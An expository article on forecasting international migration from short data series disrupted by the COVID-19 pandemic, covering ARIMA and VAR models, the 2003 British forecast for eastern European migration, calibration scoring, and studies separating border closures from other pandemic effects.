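# Forecasting cross-border migration from short records broken by the pandemic

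## What migration forecasts predict and why short, broken records make them hard

Migration forecasting estimates how many people will move across a border in a coming period, which may be the next month or the next several decades. Migration is harder to predict than births or deaths, but governments still need forecasts. They use them to set budgets for housing, schools and health care, to staff visa and asylum offices, and to draw up contingency plans, according to *What is the question to which forecasting is expected to respond*. That text is a chapter of *Migration Anticipation and Preparedness*, a 2026 handbook in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, reviewed how its members forecast migration. The OECD judges that useful predictions currently reach no further than 12 to 18 months ahead.

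Migration is hard to forecast partly because forecasters have few past observations (training data) to fit their models to. Between 2020 and 2023, border closures and emergency rules also broke the pattern in many of the series they do have.

### What the figures count

A migration flow is the number of people who move across a border in a given period, not the number of migrants living in a country. Statistics on long-term migration usually follow the United Nations' 1998 definition of a migrant as someone who moves to another country for at least twelve months. Net migration is long-term arrivals minus long-term departures. Population projections need that figure, but it doesn't show how many people moved. Net migration is 50,000 whether 60,000 people arrive and 10,000 leave or 500,000 arrive and 450,000 leave.

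Other series count events. An asylum application is a formal request for protection, which a person may make long after arriving and may repeat in a second country. Figures for irregular crossings include only those that border guards detect, so they depend on the level of patrolling as well as the number of people crossing. On the US border with Mexico, the unit is the encounter, one recorded contact between a US border officer and a person stopped at or between border crossings, so someone who tries to cross three times can be counted three times.

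### Why the records are short

Many collections began late, often because the policy behind them was new. Britain, for example, set up its Worker Registration Scheme only in May 2004, when workers from eight new member states of the European Union (EU) gained free access to its labour market. Yearly publication leaves even fewer observations. ARIMA models, the usual tools for extrapolating a series, predict a value from earlier values and earlier errors. The OECD's *What data are necessary to conduct the forecasting exercise?* gives 20 observations as the rule-of-thumb minimum for these models. An annual series that starts in 2004 reached 20 only with the figure for 2023, and four of those years fall in the pandemic and its aftermath. Monthly figures provide more observations, but twenty years of them still contain only a few recessions.

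The observations are also less reliable than they look in a table. Britain's main source was for decades the International Passenger Survey, a sample survey of travellers. *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration*, a 2019 comparison of methods on British data by Bijak, Disney and colleagues, lists its weaknesses. Only about 3,000 respondents in 2016 said they intended to migrate, and intentions differ from actual stays. Interviewers had concentrated on the largest airports and the Channel crossings, which caused problems once eastern Europeans began to arrive in large numbers. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) later revised its net migration estimates for 2001 to 2011 upwards, so models fitted to the earlier estimates had used figures that were too low. Full Fact's *Faulty figures or misinterpretation?* notes that the revision could not be applied separately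 to the new EU member states.

### Non-stationarity and three kinds of break

A series is stationary if it fluctuates around a stable level with a stable spread. A simple equation for such a series relates the flow in year t, written m_t, to the flow a year earlier:

ln(m_t) = c + φ ln(m_{t−1}) + ε_t

Here c is a constant, ε_t is an unpredictable shock, and φ measures how much of last year's deviation persists. If φ is between −1 and 1, the flow returns to its long-run level after a shock. If φ equals 1, the series is a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable change (and a steady drift if c is not zero). A random walk is non-stationary and has no long-run level to return to.

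The choice between the two equations matters more at longer horizons. Suppose a flow stands at its long-run level of 100,000 and the typical yearly shock is about 20 per cent. With φ = 0.8, the range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome is 77,000 to 129,000 one year ahead and 65,000 to 153,000 ten years ahead. A random walk without drift gives the same range at one year but 44,000 to 225,000 at ten. Twenty observations are rarely enough to tell which equation is right. With that many, the standard error on an estimated φ of 0.8 is roughly 0.13, so the true value could plausibly be 1.

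A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, so relations estimated before it no longer hold afterwards. A random walk involves no such change, because it can follow the same equation indefinitely. Some breaks occur because people under the same law decide differently, as when labour migration to Britain began to fall after the 2008 financial crisis. Others occur because a government opens or closes a route. A series can also break when the only change is in who is counted. The British series for immigrants from the rest of the EU added citizens of new member states in 2004 and again in 2007, so it would have risen even if nobody had changed their plans.

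These breaks call for different remedies. When a definition changes, statisticians can often recalculate the old series to match the new one. Rule changes are usually published with a date, so a forecaster can prepare for them even without data. Changes in behaviour are unannounced, and the first sign of one may be a run of forecast errors. In 2020 these kinds of break overlapped, and flows fell steeply while borders closed, disease spread and jobs disappeared.

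### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what its author expects to happen. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds, such as unchanged policy or a given reopening date. A projection calculates future population from specified assumptions about births, deaths and migration, whether or not anyone thinks them likely. A scenario describes a possible future, sometimes without numbers, so that planners can work out how they would respond.

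Users tend to read projections as forecasts, and projections can be scored that way. Bijak and colleagues compared the net migration assumptions in Britain's official population projections since 1970 with later survey estimates. The average error grew almost linearly with the horizon, up to the longest they examined, ten years.

Leaving out the condition can do as much damage as a bad model. The best-known case in Europe is a British forecast from 2003.

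### The forecasts before the 2004 enlargement

Ten countries joined the EU in May 2004. Eight of them were former members of the Soviet bloc (the A8, of which Poland was the largest), and existing members could restrict A8 workers' access to their labour markets for up to seven years. The British Home Office commissioned the economist Christian Dustmann and colleagues to study the likely flows to Britain. They had no usable history of migration from the A8 to Britain, so they estimated their model on flows from other countries and applied the results to the A8 under several assumptions about relative incomes. They predicted average net immigration of 5,000 to 13,000 a year over ten years. In November 2003 a minister told Parliament that the numbers "will not be significant" (Hansard, 2003).

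Politicians later described the error as anything from a factor of 10 to 2,200 per cent. Its size depends on which count the forecast is compared with. The figures below come from Dustmann and Preston's *How Early Estimates for Migration Flows after EU Enlargement in 2004* (2014), a reply to the critics, and from the House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs' *Measuring and Predicting Immigration from Eastern Europe*, an appendix to a 2008 report.

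| A8 citizens, Britain | People per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 2003, net | 5,000–13,000 | Dustmann and Preston |
| ONS estimate, net, 2004–2012 | about 50,000 | Dustmann and Preston |
| ONS estimate, net, 2005–06 | 66,000 | Select Committee on Economic Affairs |
| ONS estimate, arrivals only, 2005–06 | 84,000 | Select Committee on Economic Affairs |
| Worker registrations, 2005–06 | 216,000 | Select Committee on Economic Affairs |

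Only the net migration figures measure the same thing as the forecast. Compared with them, the top of the forecast range was too low by a factor of four or five, and the bottom by a factor of 10 to 13. Dividing worker registrations by the bottom of the range gives a factor of 43, but registrations include people who stay less than a year.

Dustmann and Preston defend the study on the grounds that it assumed Germany and other large members would open their labour markets too, whereas only Ireland and Sweden joined Britain. The study forecast that 20,000 to 210,000 people a year would move to Germany, and noted that up to a third of them might go to Britain if Germany stayed closed. Adding that third would raise the forecast for Britain by between 7,000 and 70,000 a year, and the enlarged range includes the migration that occurred.

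This answers the wilder accusations, but I would not call it a successful forecast.

A range from 12,000 to 83,000 would have been of little use to a housing department. Full Fact also quotes the study as expecting only a "small fraction" of Germany-bound migrants to choose Britain, and Dustmann told the fact-checkers that the third was a ball-park suggestion. Bijak and colleagues report that the same model was fairly accurate for Germany, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the forecast assumed Germany would lift its restrictions, and Germany kept them. Migration Watch UK (2003), a group that campaigns for lower immigration, had conceded that all such estimates were guesswork, but its estimate of 40,000 a year was closer than the model's.

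The forecast may have mattered less to policy than the later dispute over it suggests. According to *From EU expansion to Brexit* (Portes, 2025), ministers cared more about winning allies in eastern Europe, filling jobs in a strong economy and avoiding a surge in illegal work they could not police.

Forecasts elsewhere in Europe were also far too low, and the OECD faults most of the models for assuming stationary series. Bijak and colleagues tried a crude correction on data ending in 2003. They multiplied the constant c by the ratio of the EU's population after enlargement to its population before. This greatly reduced the bias of the stationary models but did little to reduce that of the random walk. They chose the correction in hindsight, but it needed only population figures and an accession date, which were already public in 2003.

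### Why adding causes does not remove the difficulty

A forecaster can also model the reasons people move, such as jobs, conflict and policy. But a model that uses unemployment, for example, needs an unemployment forecast for 2030 to predict migration in 2030. The migration forecast is then uncertain both because the unemployment forecast may be wrong and because the strength of unemployment's effect on migration is uncertain.

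Bijak and colleagues removed the first of these problems by giving their model the unemployment rates that actually occurred. Even with this "perfect foresight", the model's uncertainty ranges were far too pessimistic, though the errors in its central forecasts were reasonable. They then narrowed the test to labour migration, where unemployment ought to matter most. Unemployment explained past migration, but the forecasts missed the downturn after 2008. They suggest that such failures occur partly because families follow workers, and networks of earlier migrants keep a flow going after the jobs that started it have gone.

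Conflict is no easier to predict. Most destination countries were caught off guard in 2015–16, when Syrian refugees reached Europe, and again in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, although the OECD finds that warning signs are visible in retrospect. Policy is also hard to account for, because a government that expects a surge may tighten its rules and so make the forecast wrong. Policy data go out of date too. Of the indices the OECD reviews, one widely used measure of how restrictive immigration law is stops in 2010, and the extended version of another stops in 2020, just as the pandemic's emergency rules began.

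### Predictive distributions and how to score them

A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible outcome instead of forecasting a single number. Planners usually see it as percentiles. If a yearly forecast puts the 95th percentile at 80,000, arrivals should exceed 80,000 about once in 20 years, as the OECD's *How should forecasts be presented to policymakers* explains. This holds only if the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

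To check calibration, a forecaster holds back the latest observations, fits the model to the rest and counts how many of the held-back values fall inside the forecast ranges. In an example from the OECD's *How can the model be evaluated?*, about five of ten values should fall inside the 50 per cent range and about eight inside the 80 per cent range. This test is imprecise with short records, because even a perfectly calibrated 80 per cent range will contain six or fewer of ten independent outcomes about one time in eight, and three or fewer of five about one time in four. Extreme percentiles are even harder to check, so the OECD sees a case for testing the 50 and 80 per cent ranges rather than the 99 per cent one.

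Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it with ranges too wide to be of use. A score has to reward narrow ranges as well. The pinball loss does this for one percentile at a time. Let τ be the percentile as a fraction, q the forecast and y the outcome:

L(q, y) = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q

L(q, y) = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.5, forecasts that are too low or too high by the same amount get the same penalty. With τ = 0.9, the penalty per person is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high.

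The same arithmetic gives the percentile a planner should use. Suppose a reception service loses 9 for each missing bed and 1 for each empty one. An extra bed saves 9 if demand exceeds the current plan and wastes 1 if it does not, so the service should add beds until the probability that demand stays within the plan reaches 9/(9+1) = 0.9, the 90th percentile. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 beds, planning for the median of 1,500 costs 1,250 on average, compared with 450 for the 90th percentile of 1,900 and 500 for all 2,000. If idle staff cost an office three times as much as a backlog, it should use the 25th percentile of the same distribution.

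Forecasters judge the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the average pinball loss over all percentiles. A lower score is better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so forecasters can score a simple guess and an elaborate model on the same scale.

### What governments do now

Government forecasting is most developed for asylum. The OECD's *Current state of play*, which draws mainly on a questionnaire to 16 member countries, finds that at least 13 countries regularly forecast asylum applications. Eight forecast labour migration every year, five forecast international students and four forecast family migrants. Only Sweden and the United States predict irregular border crossings. Most EU countries use a risk model from Frontex, the EU's border agency, but the model does not estimate future flows directly.

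To forecast asylum applications, several governments combine past applications with expert opinion. The US border forecast uses more inputs, including encounters recorded by Mexico, US unemployment, money sent home by migrants, and deaths from violence in the countries of origin. Britain uses long-term migration by reason and stay rates, the share of an arriving group still in the country a given number of years later. Governments have been slow to adopt data from web searches, news databases and social media, and access to these sources can also be interrupted. The social network X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and an outage interrupted GDELT, a large database of news events, in July 2025, according to the OECD.

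Forecasters still use ARIMA models for the few flows that are steady enough, such as family migration. For the others, the OECD reports a move towards machine learning and Bayesian models, which combine data with prior judgement. The British evidence gives little reason to expect any one model to be best. Bijak and colleagues assessed 198 combinations of model and series, and forecast errors were small only where the flow was fairly stable, as with British citizens. No model did well on short series or across a structural break.

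The OECD advises governments to test each model on held-back data against a simple benchmark, and to check its calibration. Analysts in finance routinely test a model using only the data available at some past date, but migration forecasters seldom do. Hardly anyone tests expert judgement this way, although most government systems rely on it. The OECD also observes that governments tend not to share their models, data sources and scenarios, which leaves outsiders with few past forecasts to score.

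## The fall of 2020: separating closed borders from disease and lost jobs

Within a few weeks in March 2020, governments closed borders and ordered people to stay at home, while infections spread and employers cut jobs. Any of these can reduce migration. A single series of arrival counts measures only their combined effect, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from closed borders.

Forecasters need to separate the causes of the fall because some last longer than others. A government can reopen a border on an announced date, but lost jobs and savings take longer to replace. People may also stop wanting to move. *COVID-19 responses restricted abilities and aspirations for mobility and migration*, based on interviews in six cities including Accra, Brussels and Dhaka, found that people saw migration as riskier than before. A forecaster who attributes the whole fall to closed borders will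 expect migration to return as soon as they reopen, earlier than one who attributes it to lost jobs.

### How correlated causes inflate uncertainty

Economists call this an identification problem, because the same data fit several different divisions of the effect. Suppose a forecaster regresses migration on several causes. The variance of the estimated effect of cause j is

Var(b_j) = σ² / (n s_j²) × 1 / (1 − R_j²)

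Here σ² is the variance of the shocks the model doesn't explain, n is the number of observations, s_j² is the variance of the cause, and R_j² is the share of its variation that the other causes predict. The last factor, 1/(1 − R_j²), is the variance inflation factor, which equals 1 if the cause varies independently of the others.

Suppose a model has only two causes, border closures and domestic lockdowns, and their correlation is 0.95. Then R² is 0.95² = 0.9025, and the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10. The forecaster would need about ten times as many observations to estimate each effect as precisely as if the causes were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is about 50, and if the two causes are perfectly correlated, their effects can't be estimated separately.

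A forecaster can estimate the combined effect of closures and lockdowns fairly well and still have almost no idea which had the larger effect. If both causes are on the same scale and have correlation r, the variance of the sum of their estimated effects is proportional to 2/(1 + r), and the variance of the difference is proportional to 2/(1 − r). At r = 0.95, these are about 1 and 40.

In *Cross-border mobility responses to COVID-19 in Europe*, Docquier, Golenvaux and colleagues (2022) followed the daily movements of Facebook users between 45 pairs of neighbouring countries. Traffic fell by 82 per cent between the end of February and early April 2020. European containment policies were so strongly correlated that the researchers also ran their models with two composite indices in place of the individual measures. In the models with individual measures, school closures in the country of origin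 predicted traffic best, and international travel bans predicted it poorly.

That ranking is weak evidence about migration. The team measured a policy's importance by shuffling its values and seeing how much the predictions worsened, which understates the importance of any policy that the model can replace with a correlated one. The team also estimated that fewer than two in every thousand daily border crossings in 2019 were by people migrating. Most of the rest were by commuters and air passengers, and a school closure affects a commuter with children differently from a family moving to another continent.

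### A monthly estimate for the world

Few countries publish monthly migration figures, so a worldwide view of 2020 has to come from other data. *Measuring global migration flows using online data* (Chi, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 3 billion Facebook users to estimate monthly flows between 181 countries from January 2019 to December 2022. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

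An algorithm first assigns each user a home country, using signals such as internet addresses and the location on the user's profile. It then looks for two adjoining periods of at least 12 months in different countries, allowing absences of up to 60 days, and dates the migration to the switch between them. Finally, the team scales up the number of migrating users to the whole population. Each migrant from a given country of origin counts as W people, where

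W = 1 / (I × p + (1 − I) × r)

Here p is the share of the origin country's population that uses Facebook, I is its income per head as a fraction of the richest country's, and r is a correction that is the same for all countries in a given year. For a rich country, W is close to 1/p. In poor countries, Facebook users migrate more than other people, so weighting by 1/p would overestimate migration. For Sweden in 2019, Chi and colleagues got 165,000 arrivals using 1/p and 112,000 using the full formula. The official count was 108,000.

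The team chose r each year to match official arrivals in New Zealand. The best value fell from 0.46 in 2019 to 0.41 in 2020. For the poorest countries, W is close to 1/r, so this change alone raised their estimated emigration by about 12 per cent. That increase is based on data from a country that had almost completely closed its border, but the distortion may be small in practice. In Sweden, whose arrivals were not used to choose r, estimated arrivals fell by 25 per cent between 2019 and 2020, while official arrivals fell by 29 per cent.

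Chi and colleagues report that global migration fell by 64 per cent after the pandemic began and started to recover after July 2020. *Migration fell during the pandemic, but not in the ways we think* (2025), a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, gives the 64 per cent as the decline "in 2020", but it looks more like the decline in the worst months. In the yearly estimates, arrivals fell by 53 per cent in Canada, 33 per cent in Belgium and 27 per cent in Austria. A forecaster with annual data who entered a 64 per cent shock for 2020 would probably overstate the fall.

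The team also compared arrivals with the Oxford stringency index, which scores a country's pandemic rules from 0 to 100. A 10-point increase was associated with 5.1 per cent fewer immigrants the following month. Compounded over the whole scale, this gives a fall of 41 per cent, well short of 64 per cent. The remainder could reflect rules in other countries, cancelled flights, fear or lost jobs. The relationship could also be steeper at some points of the scale than at others.

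Even the part of the fall that the index accounts for has no single cause. The index combines nine kinds of measure, from school closures to international travel controls, so ten points can come from closing schools as easily as from closing the border. Governments also tightened their rules when infections rose. Chi and colleagues attribute the fall partly to border controls. This is plausible, but the correlation cannot establish it.

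### What seven European countries would have received

Another approach is to compare recorded migration with a counterfactual forecast of what would have happened without the pandemic. González-Leonardo, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the differentiated impacts of COVID-19 on the immigration flows to Europe*, did this for the seven countries whose Eurostat series by country of origin were long enough. Even these series had only eight yearly observations, from 2012 to 2019, which is very few for an ARIMA model. The team fitted a model to each country's total immigration and to the flow from each of its ten main origins, 77 models in all. They called a gap statistically significant if the recorded figure fell outside the forecast's 95 per cent range.

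| Country | Arrivals, 2019 | Forecast for 2020 (95% range) | Recorded, 2020 | Gap, 2020 | Gap, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 750,000 | 857,000 (795,000–919,000) | 468,000 | −45% | −45% |
| Norway | 49,000 | 49,000 (40,000–58,000) | 36,000 | −25% | +11% |
| Italy | 333,000 | 316,000 (263,000–368,000) | 248,000 | −22% | +1% |
| Netherlands | 216,000 | 216,000 (184,000–247,000) | 182,000 | −16% | −1% |
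| Denmark | 61,000 | 66,000 (52,000–81,000) | 57,000 | −14% | −4% |
| Austria | 109,000 | 117,000 (74,000–159,000) | 104,000 | −11% | +2% |
| Finland | 33,000 | 32,000 (29,000–35,000) | 33,000 | +4% | +15% |

In 2020 the shortfall was significant in Spain, Norway, Italy and the Netherlands. By 2021 it was still significant only in Spain, and Finland's arrivals were above the forecast range.

All of this assumes that without the pandemic each series would have continued as the model extrapolated it. With eight observations, the extrapolations are very simple. For Austria, Denmark, Finland and Italy, the forecast is the plain average of the eight years. For the Netherlands and Norway, it repeats the 2019 figure. For Spain, it adds the increase between 2018 and 2019, about 107,000, again in both 2020 and 2021.

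Spain's result depends heavily on that last rule. Immigration to Spain had risen every year since 2013, but it might not have risen by another 107,000 in both 2020 and 2021. If arrivals had instead stayed at their 2019 level, the shortfall would have been 38 per cent in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2021. The published shortfall grows from 389,000 people to 435,000, while the alternative shrinks from 283,000 to 222,000. The shortfall is large in both years on either assumption, but Spain appears to be recovering in 2021 only if arrivals would have stayed at their 2019 level.

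Austria's series, by contrast, includes the refugee arrivals of 2015, which widened the forecast range so much that immigration could have been 36 per cent below the forecast without the difference counting as significant. The Austrian result therefore doesn't show that the pandemic had little effect there.

Most of the significant shortfalls were in flows from countries outside the Schengen Area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. Flows within the area generally changed less. Arrivals in Spain from Morocco and several Latin American countries were 45 to 60 per cent below forecast in 2020. Some of the shortfalls remained whichever extrapolation was used. Norway received 1,424 people from the Philippines in 2019, 577 in 2020 and 516 in 2021, and Italy's arrivals from Brazil fell from about 29,500 to 10,700 and then to 10,100.

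González-Leonardo and colleagues attribute the difference to entry rules, which European governments relaxed sooner for people coming from inside the area. This is probably part of the answer, but Romania was outside Schengen and its citizens could still settle in Spain because it was in the EU, yet arrivals from Romania were 46 per cent below forecast. Arrivals from Italy, which is in Schengen, were 34 per cent below forecast and outside the forecast range. Spain had strict domestic rules and a deep recession in 2020, and either could have deterred people who were free to enter.

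To separate these causes, the team regressed the gaps for the 70 flows in both years on several possible drivers. With the other drivers held constant, flows from Schengen countries had gaps 13 percentage points more favourable than other flows. Each additional point on the destination's stringency index was associated with a gap 0.55 percentage points worse, and each additional percentage point of economic growth there with a gap 0.88 percentage points better. Conditions in the country of origin made no detectable difference.

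I would not use these coefficients in a forecast. The 140 observations contain only 14 different values of stringency and growth at destination, one for each country and year, so the standard errors are probably too small. The team calls the effect of distance small, but at −0.003 per kilometre it amounts to 24 points for an origin 8,000 kilometres away, more than the Schengen effect. No Schengen country is that far from the others, so the effects of distance and entry rules are hard to separate in this regression.

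The group's earlier paper, *Quantifying the impact of COVID-19 on immigration in receiving high-income countries* (González-Leonardo, Potančoková and colleagues, 2023), pointed to different causes. It applied the same counterfactual method to the national totals for 2020. According to a press release carried by idw, a German science news service, travel restrictions, mobility restrictions and stay-at-home rules were associated with declines in immigration, whereas unemployment and the closure of schools and workplaces showed no effect. The later regression found that the destination's economy mattered, and Docquier and colleagues found that school closures best predicted border traffic. The studies measure different things, so they need not agree, but variance inflation would also produce unstable rankings like these.

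### Using differences in the timing of travel bans

More observations from places where all the shocks hit together would help little. Isolating the effect of closed borders requires places where the border closed but the other shocks were mild, or where it stayed open but they were severe. Klein, Weber and Zagheni (2024), in *Stop, in the Name of COVID!*, looked for such differences among migrants from Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and Senegal in 23 destination countries, covering 89 origin-destination pairs. Italy banned entry from these four countries early. The United States and Britain imposed no ban on them between February and May 2020, although Britain had some of the highest excess mortality. Germany and Canada restricted entry early but had slightly milder domestic rules than Italy or Spain.

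Their data came from Facebook's advertising platform, which shows how many users in a country used to live in another. From these counts they estimated the migrant stock, the number of migrants from each origin living in each destination, at roughly monthly intervals. They scored travel restrictions from 0 to 1 by the share of days in the interval on which a total ban applied, with a day of partial restrictions counting as half. The model was

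ln(Y_odt) = α_od + β₁ ln(Y_od,t−1) + β₂ T_odt + controls + ε_odt

where Y_odt is the stock from origin o in destination d at time t, T_odt is the restriction score, and α_od absorbs every permanent difference between pairs. The effect of a month-long total ban is exp(β₂) − 1. The controls were excess mortality, the stringency of rules in both countries, and an indicator for March 2020 onwards. To reduce the collinearity, the team removed international travel rules from the stringency index and recalculated it from the eight remaining components.

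| Change | Effect on the migrant stock |
|---|---|
| Month-long entry ban, no controls | −3.39% |
| Month-long entry ban, all controls | +5.47% |
| One more point of stringency at destination | −0.25% |
| One more point of stringency at origin | +0.13% |
| One more excess death per 100,000 at destination | +0.11% |
| One more excess death per 100,000 at origin | −1.75% |
| March 2020 or later | −3.11% |

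Bans seem to reduce the number of migrants when the model has no control variables. The estimated effect shrinks towards zero once the model includes the indicator for March 2020 onwards, and becomes positive once the model includes the stringency of domestic rules. Klein and colleagues conclude that the pandemic's other disruptions caused the decline, and that bans kept more people from leaving than from arriving. Migrants who lost their jobs would normally have gone home, but many could not.

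Collinearity alone does not explain the change of sign. Adding the controls raised the standard error on the ban from 0.012 to 0.021, which roughly tripled the variance. If nothing else had changed, that would correspond to an R² of about 0.66, well below the 0.9 in the earlier example. The coefficient moved from −0.035 to 0.053, a shift of more than four times the larger standard error. The bans varied enough for the model to produce an estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from about +1 to +10 per cent, but it is unclear what that estimate measures.

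A migrant stock rises if more people arrive or if fewer leave, and the data do not distinguish the two. Klein and colleagues use other reports of stranded migrants to infer that departures fell. They also scale the Facebook counts to an official total of foreign-born residents that changes only once a year, so within 2020 the outcome changes only when a group's share of all migrants on Facebook changes. A ban that trapped every nationality equally would leave those shares unchanged, whereas Algerians' share of migrants in France could rise because other foreigners went home faster. The positive estimate therefore shows that the affected groups grew relative to other migrants, but not that their numbers rose.

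The restriction score is crude as well. Governments issued almost 1,000 exceptions to their travel rules, including for farm workers and family members. Klein and colleagues accept that the general stringency index may partly capture the real severity of border rules. If so, controlling for stringency removes part of the effect they want to measure. They also did not expect to find that higher excess mortality in a country was associated with more migrants staying there or moving there. In March 2020, Facebook may also have changed how it classifies migrants, and the indicator for that period cannot separate the effect of such a change from that of the start of the pandemic.

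The team also converts its results into numbers of people for each pair of countries. A month-long ban is associated with 28,536 fewer Algerians in France in the model without controls and 46,086 more in the full model. For Senegalese in Tunisia, the figures are 5 fewer and 7 more. Within each model, all 89 estimates apply the same percentage to different stocks, so they are not separate findings. They show where the large communities live, but not whether bans worked differently from one route to another.

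### The exchange over arrivals and departures

Klein and Weber applied this argument to the worldwide estimates in a December 2025 letter to the journal PNAS, *The COVID-19 pandemic had heterogeneous effects on migration dynamics*. They accept that migration fell and that stricter countries received fewer people, but object that Chi and colleagues do not separate border closures, domestic rules and the pandemic itself. They argue that domestic restrictions mainly reduced arrivals, while border closures mainly reduced departures by stranding people who wanted to go home.

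The criticism of the index is right. A world total also cannot show whether a country's rules kept people out or kept them in, because every migrant in it left one country and arrived in another. The letter's own claim has weaker support, since the letter contains no new estimates. It relies on the 2024 study, which covered four countries of origin and three months of restrictions, and on reports from the time about stranded migrants. Chi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

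Klein and Weber point out that the Chi dataset is detailed enough to settle the matter, since it records monthly flows in each direction. For a rough look, the table shows how the yearly totals changed between 2019 and 2020, calculated from the estimates of Chi and colleagues.

| Country | Arrivals | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | −53% | −12% |
| Australia | −53% | −14% |
| United Arab Emirates | −48% | +4% |
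| Belgium | −33% | −22% |
| Austria | −27% | +4% |

Arrivals fell much further than departures in most of these countries, including Australia, where restrictions stayed relatively high throughout. This does not necessarily contradict the letter, which is about what would have happened with open borders. If lost jobs would otherwise have sent many more migrants home, closing the border could have prevented a large number of departures even though total departures fell only slightly.

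A proper test would model arrivals and departures separately for each pair of countries and each month, with border rules and domestic rules as separate variables. It would still depend on places where border and domestic rules diverged, so adding more countries that imposed both in the same week would barely improve it.

### What a forecaster can carry over

Arrivals and departures need separate equations, each with its own pandemic effect. In Canada, for example, the Facebook estimates show net migration falling from 518,000 in 2019 to 147,000 in 2020, because far fewer people came while people kept leaving at close to the usual rate. A forecaster who correctly predicted the fall in arrivals but applied the same percentage drop to departures would have expected net migration of 243,000 in 2020.

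Disease, lost jobs, lockdowns and closed borders all hit together in 2020, so one country's figures for that year can give an estimate of their combined effect but not of their separate effects. A forecaster can reuse the combined estimate for a future shock in which all four return together. It does not show how far migration would fall if only the border closed. Comparisons between countries can narrow the range of possible effects, but so far they disagree even about whether the effect on the number of migrants in a country is positive or negative.

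The recovery does not show what caused the fall either. Arrivals rebounded in many places after governments lifted restrictions, but domestic and border rules were lifted over the same months, while employers were hiring again. A forecaster also has to decide whether to keep these months in the training data, and that choice can change a model's estimates even if the model does not separate the causes of the fall.

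## Migration and the European economy: what to do with the pandemic observations

A forecaster fitting a model to European migration today has to decide how to treat the data from 2020. A few months can be dropped from a long monthly record of employment or prices without much damage, but a single pandemic year may be a tenth of a migration record. Standard models had trouble with short records and sudden changes well before the pandemic.

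### How standard models did on British data

Bijak and colleagues cut their British series off at two dates and forecast the years that followed. The 2003 cut-off, just before EU enlargement, leaves ten years of data to score the forecasts against, and the 2008 cut-off, at the start of the financial crisis, leaves five.

In 180 of the 198 tests they applied five ARIMA-type models to nine flows. These were a random walk with drift, a model that relates each year's flow to the previous year's through φ (an AR(1) model), the same model with a term for last year's error, an AR(1) model of yearly changes, and an AR(1) model around a straight-line trend. They fitted each model once to the data alone and once with Bayesian priors, which are initial assumptions about the parameters that the data then revise. Most of the remaining tests extrapolated the errors of past official projections or added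 unemployment u_t:

ln(m_t) = c + φ ln(m_{t−1}) + β₀ u_t + β₁ u_{t−1} + ε_t

The team graded each model on its average percentage error and on how many outcomes fell inside its 50 and 80 per cent ranges. The AR(1) model did well on long, stable series, where the random walk did worse because its drift carried the forecast away from the usual level. On unstable series such as asylum applications, the AR(1) model kept pulling the forecast back towards a level that the series had left. The random walk gave more realistic ranges for these series, but its central forecasts could still be far off.

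Disney, Wiśniowski and colleagues (2015), in their *Migration Forecasting report* for the British government's migration advisers, list 12 observations for new National Insurance numbers issued to foreigners and between 9 and 13 for foreign students. They used only Bayesian models on these short series, and the results depended heavily on the priors. Changing the priors made little difference on the long series for total immigration. A forecast from 12 observations therefore partly reflects the forecaster's opinion about whether the series is stationary.

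### Predicting migration and the economy together

The equation with unemployment needs someone else's forecast of unemployment. A vector autoregression (VAR) produces its own, because it predicts each variable from recent values of all of them. With migration m and unemployment u, and one lag, it consists of two equations:

m_t = c₁ + a₁₁ m_{t−1} + a₁₂ u_{t−1} + ε₁_t

u_t = c₂ + a₂₁ m_{t−1} + a₂₂ u_{t−1} + ε₂_t

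To forecast two years ahead, the forecaster puts the one-year forecasts of both variables back into the equations. Unemployment remains hard to predict, but the forecast range for migration now includes that uncertainty.

A mixed-frequency VAR requires many coefficients. Barker and Bijak (2025), in *Mixed-frequency VAR*, use four quarterly lags of six variables: a migration rate per 1,000 residents, GDP, wages, employment, unemployment, and wages relative to the 15 older EU members. Each equation has 6 × 4 = 24 lag coefficients, and the whole system has 144. Their data run from 2002 to 2019, but they held back the last two years for testing, which left only 16 yearly migration figures per country to fit the model.

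Barker and Bijak deal with this partly by pooling, which means estimating many series together so that they share information. They divide 26 European countries into four groups by income and net migration, and fit one set of coefficients to each group:

y_{i,t} = Ψ₁ y_{i,t−1} + Ψ₂ y_{i,t−2} + Ψ₃ y_{i,t−3} + Ψ₄ y_{i,t−4} + ε_{i,t}

Here y_{i,t} holds the six variables for country i in quarter t, and each Ψ is a six-by-six table of coefficients. The model also includes the size of the common European labour market, which jumps when new members join, so the forecaster supplies each enlargement as data instead of relying on the model to detect the break. The model is run separately for immigration, emigration and net migration.

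The economic data are quarterly, whereas the migration data are yearly. A mixed-frequency model treats quarterly migration as unobserved and requires only that four quarters average to the published figure:

published yearly rate = ¼ (m_Q1 + m_Q2 + m_Q3 + m_Q4)

If the published annual rate is 8 per 1,000 and the economy picked up in the second half of the year, the model might estimate quarterly values of 7, 7.5, 8.5 and 9, expressed as annual rates. Other quarterly paths also average 8, so Barker and Bijak drew 10,000 of them, ran the panel model on each and combined the forecasts.

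This keeps the detail in the economic data but adds no observations of migration. It may also exaggerate the link between migration and the economy, because the first step uses economic data to fill in the missing quarters and the second estimates how migration follows the economy.

### What the European model achieved

An earlier version in *Uncertainty in Migration Scenarios* (Barker and Bijak, 2021) used slightly different variables and country groups. Its results for 2018 and 2019 show the general pattern. The coverage columns give the percentage of quarterly outcomes that fell inside the model's 67 per cent ranges, which would be about 67 for a well-calibrated model.

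| Country group, 2021 version | Average error, immigration | Average error, net migration | Coverage, immigration | Coverage, net migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
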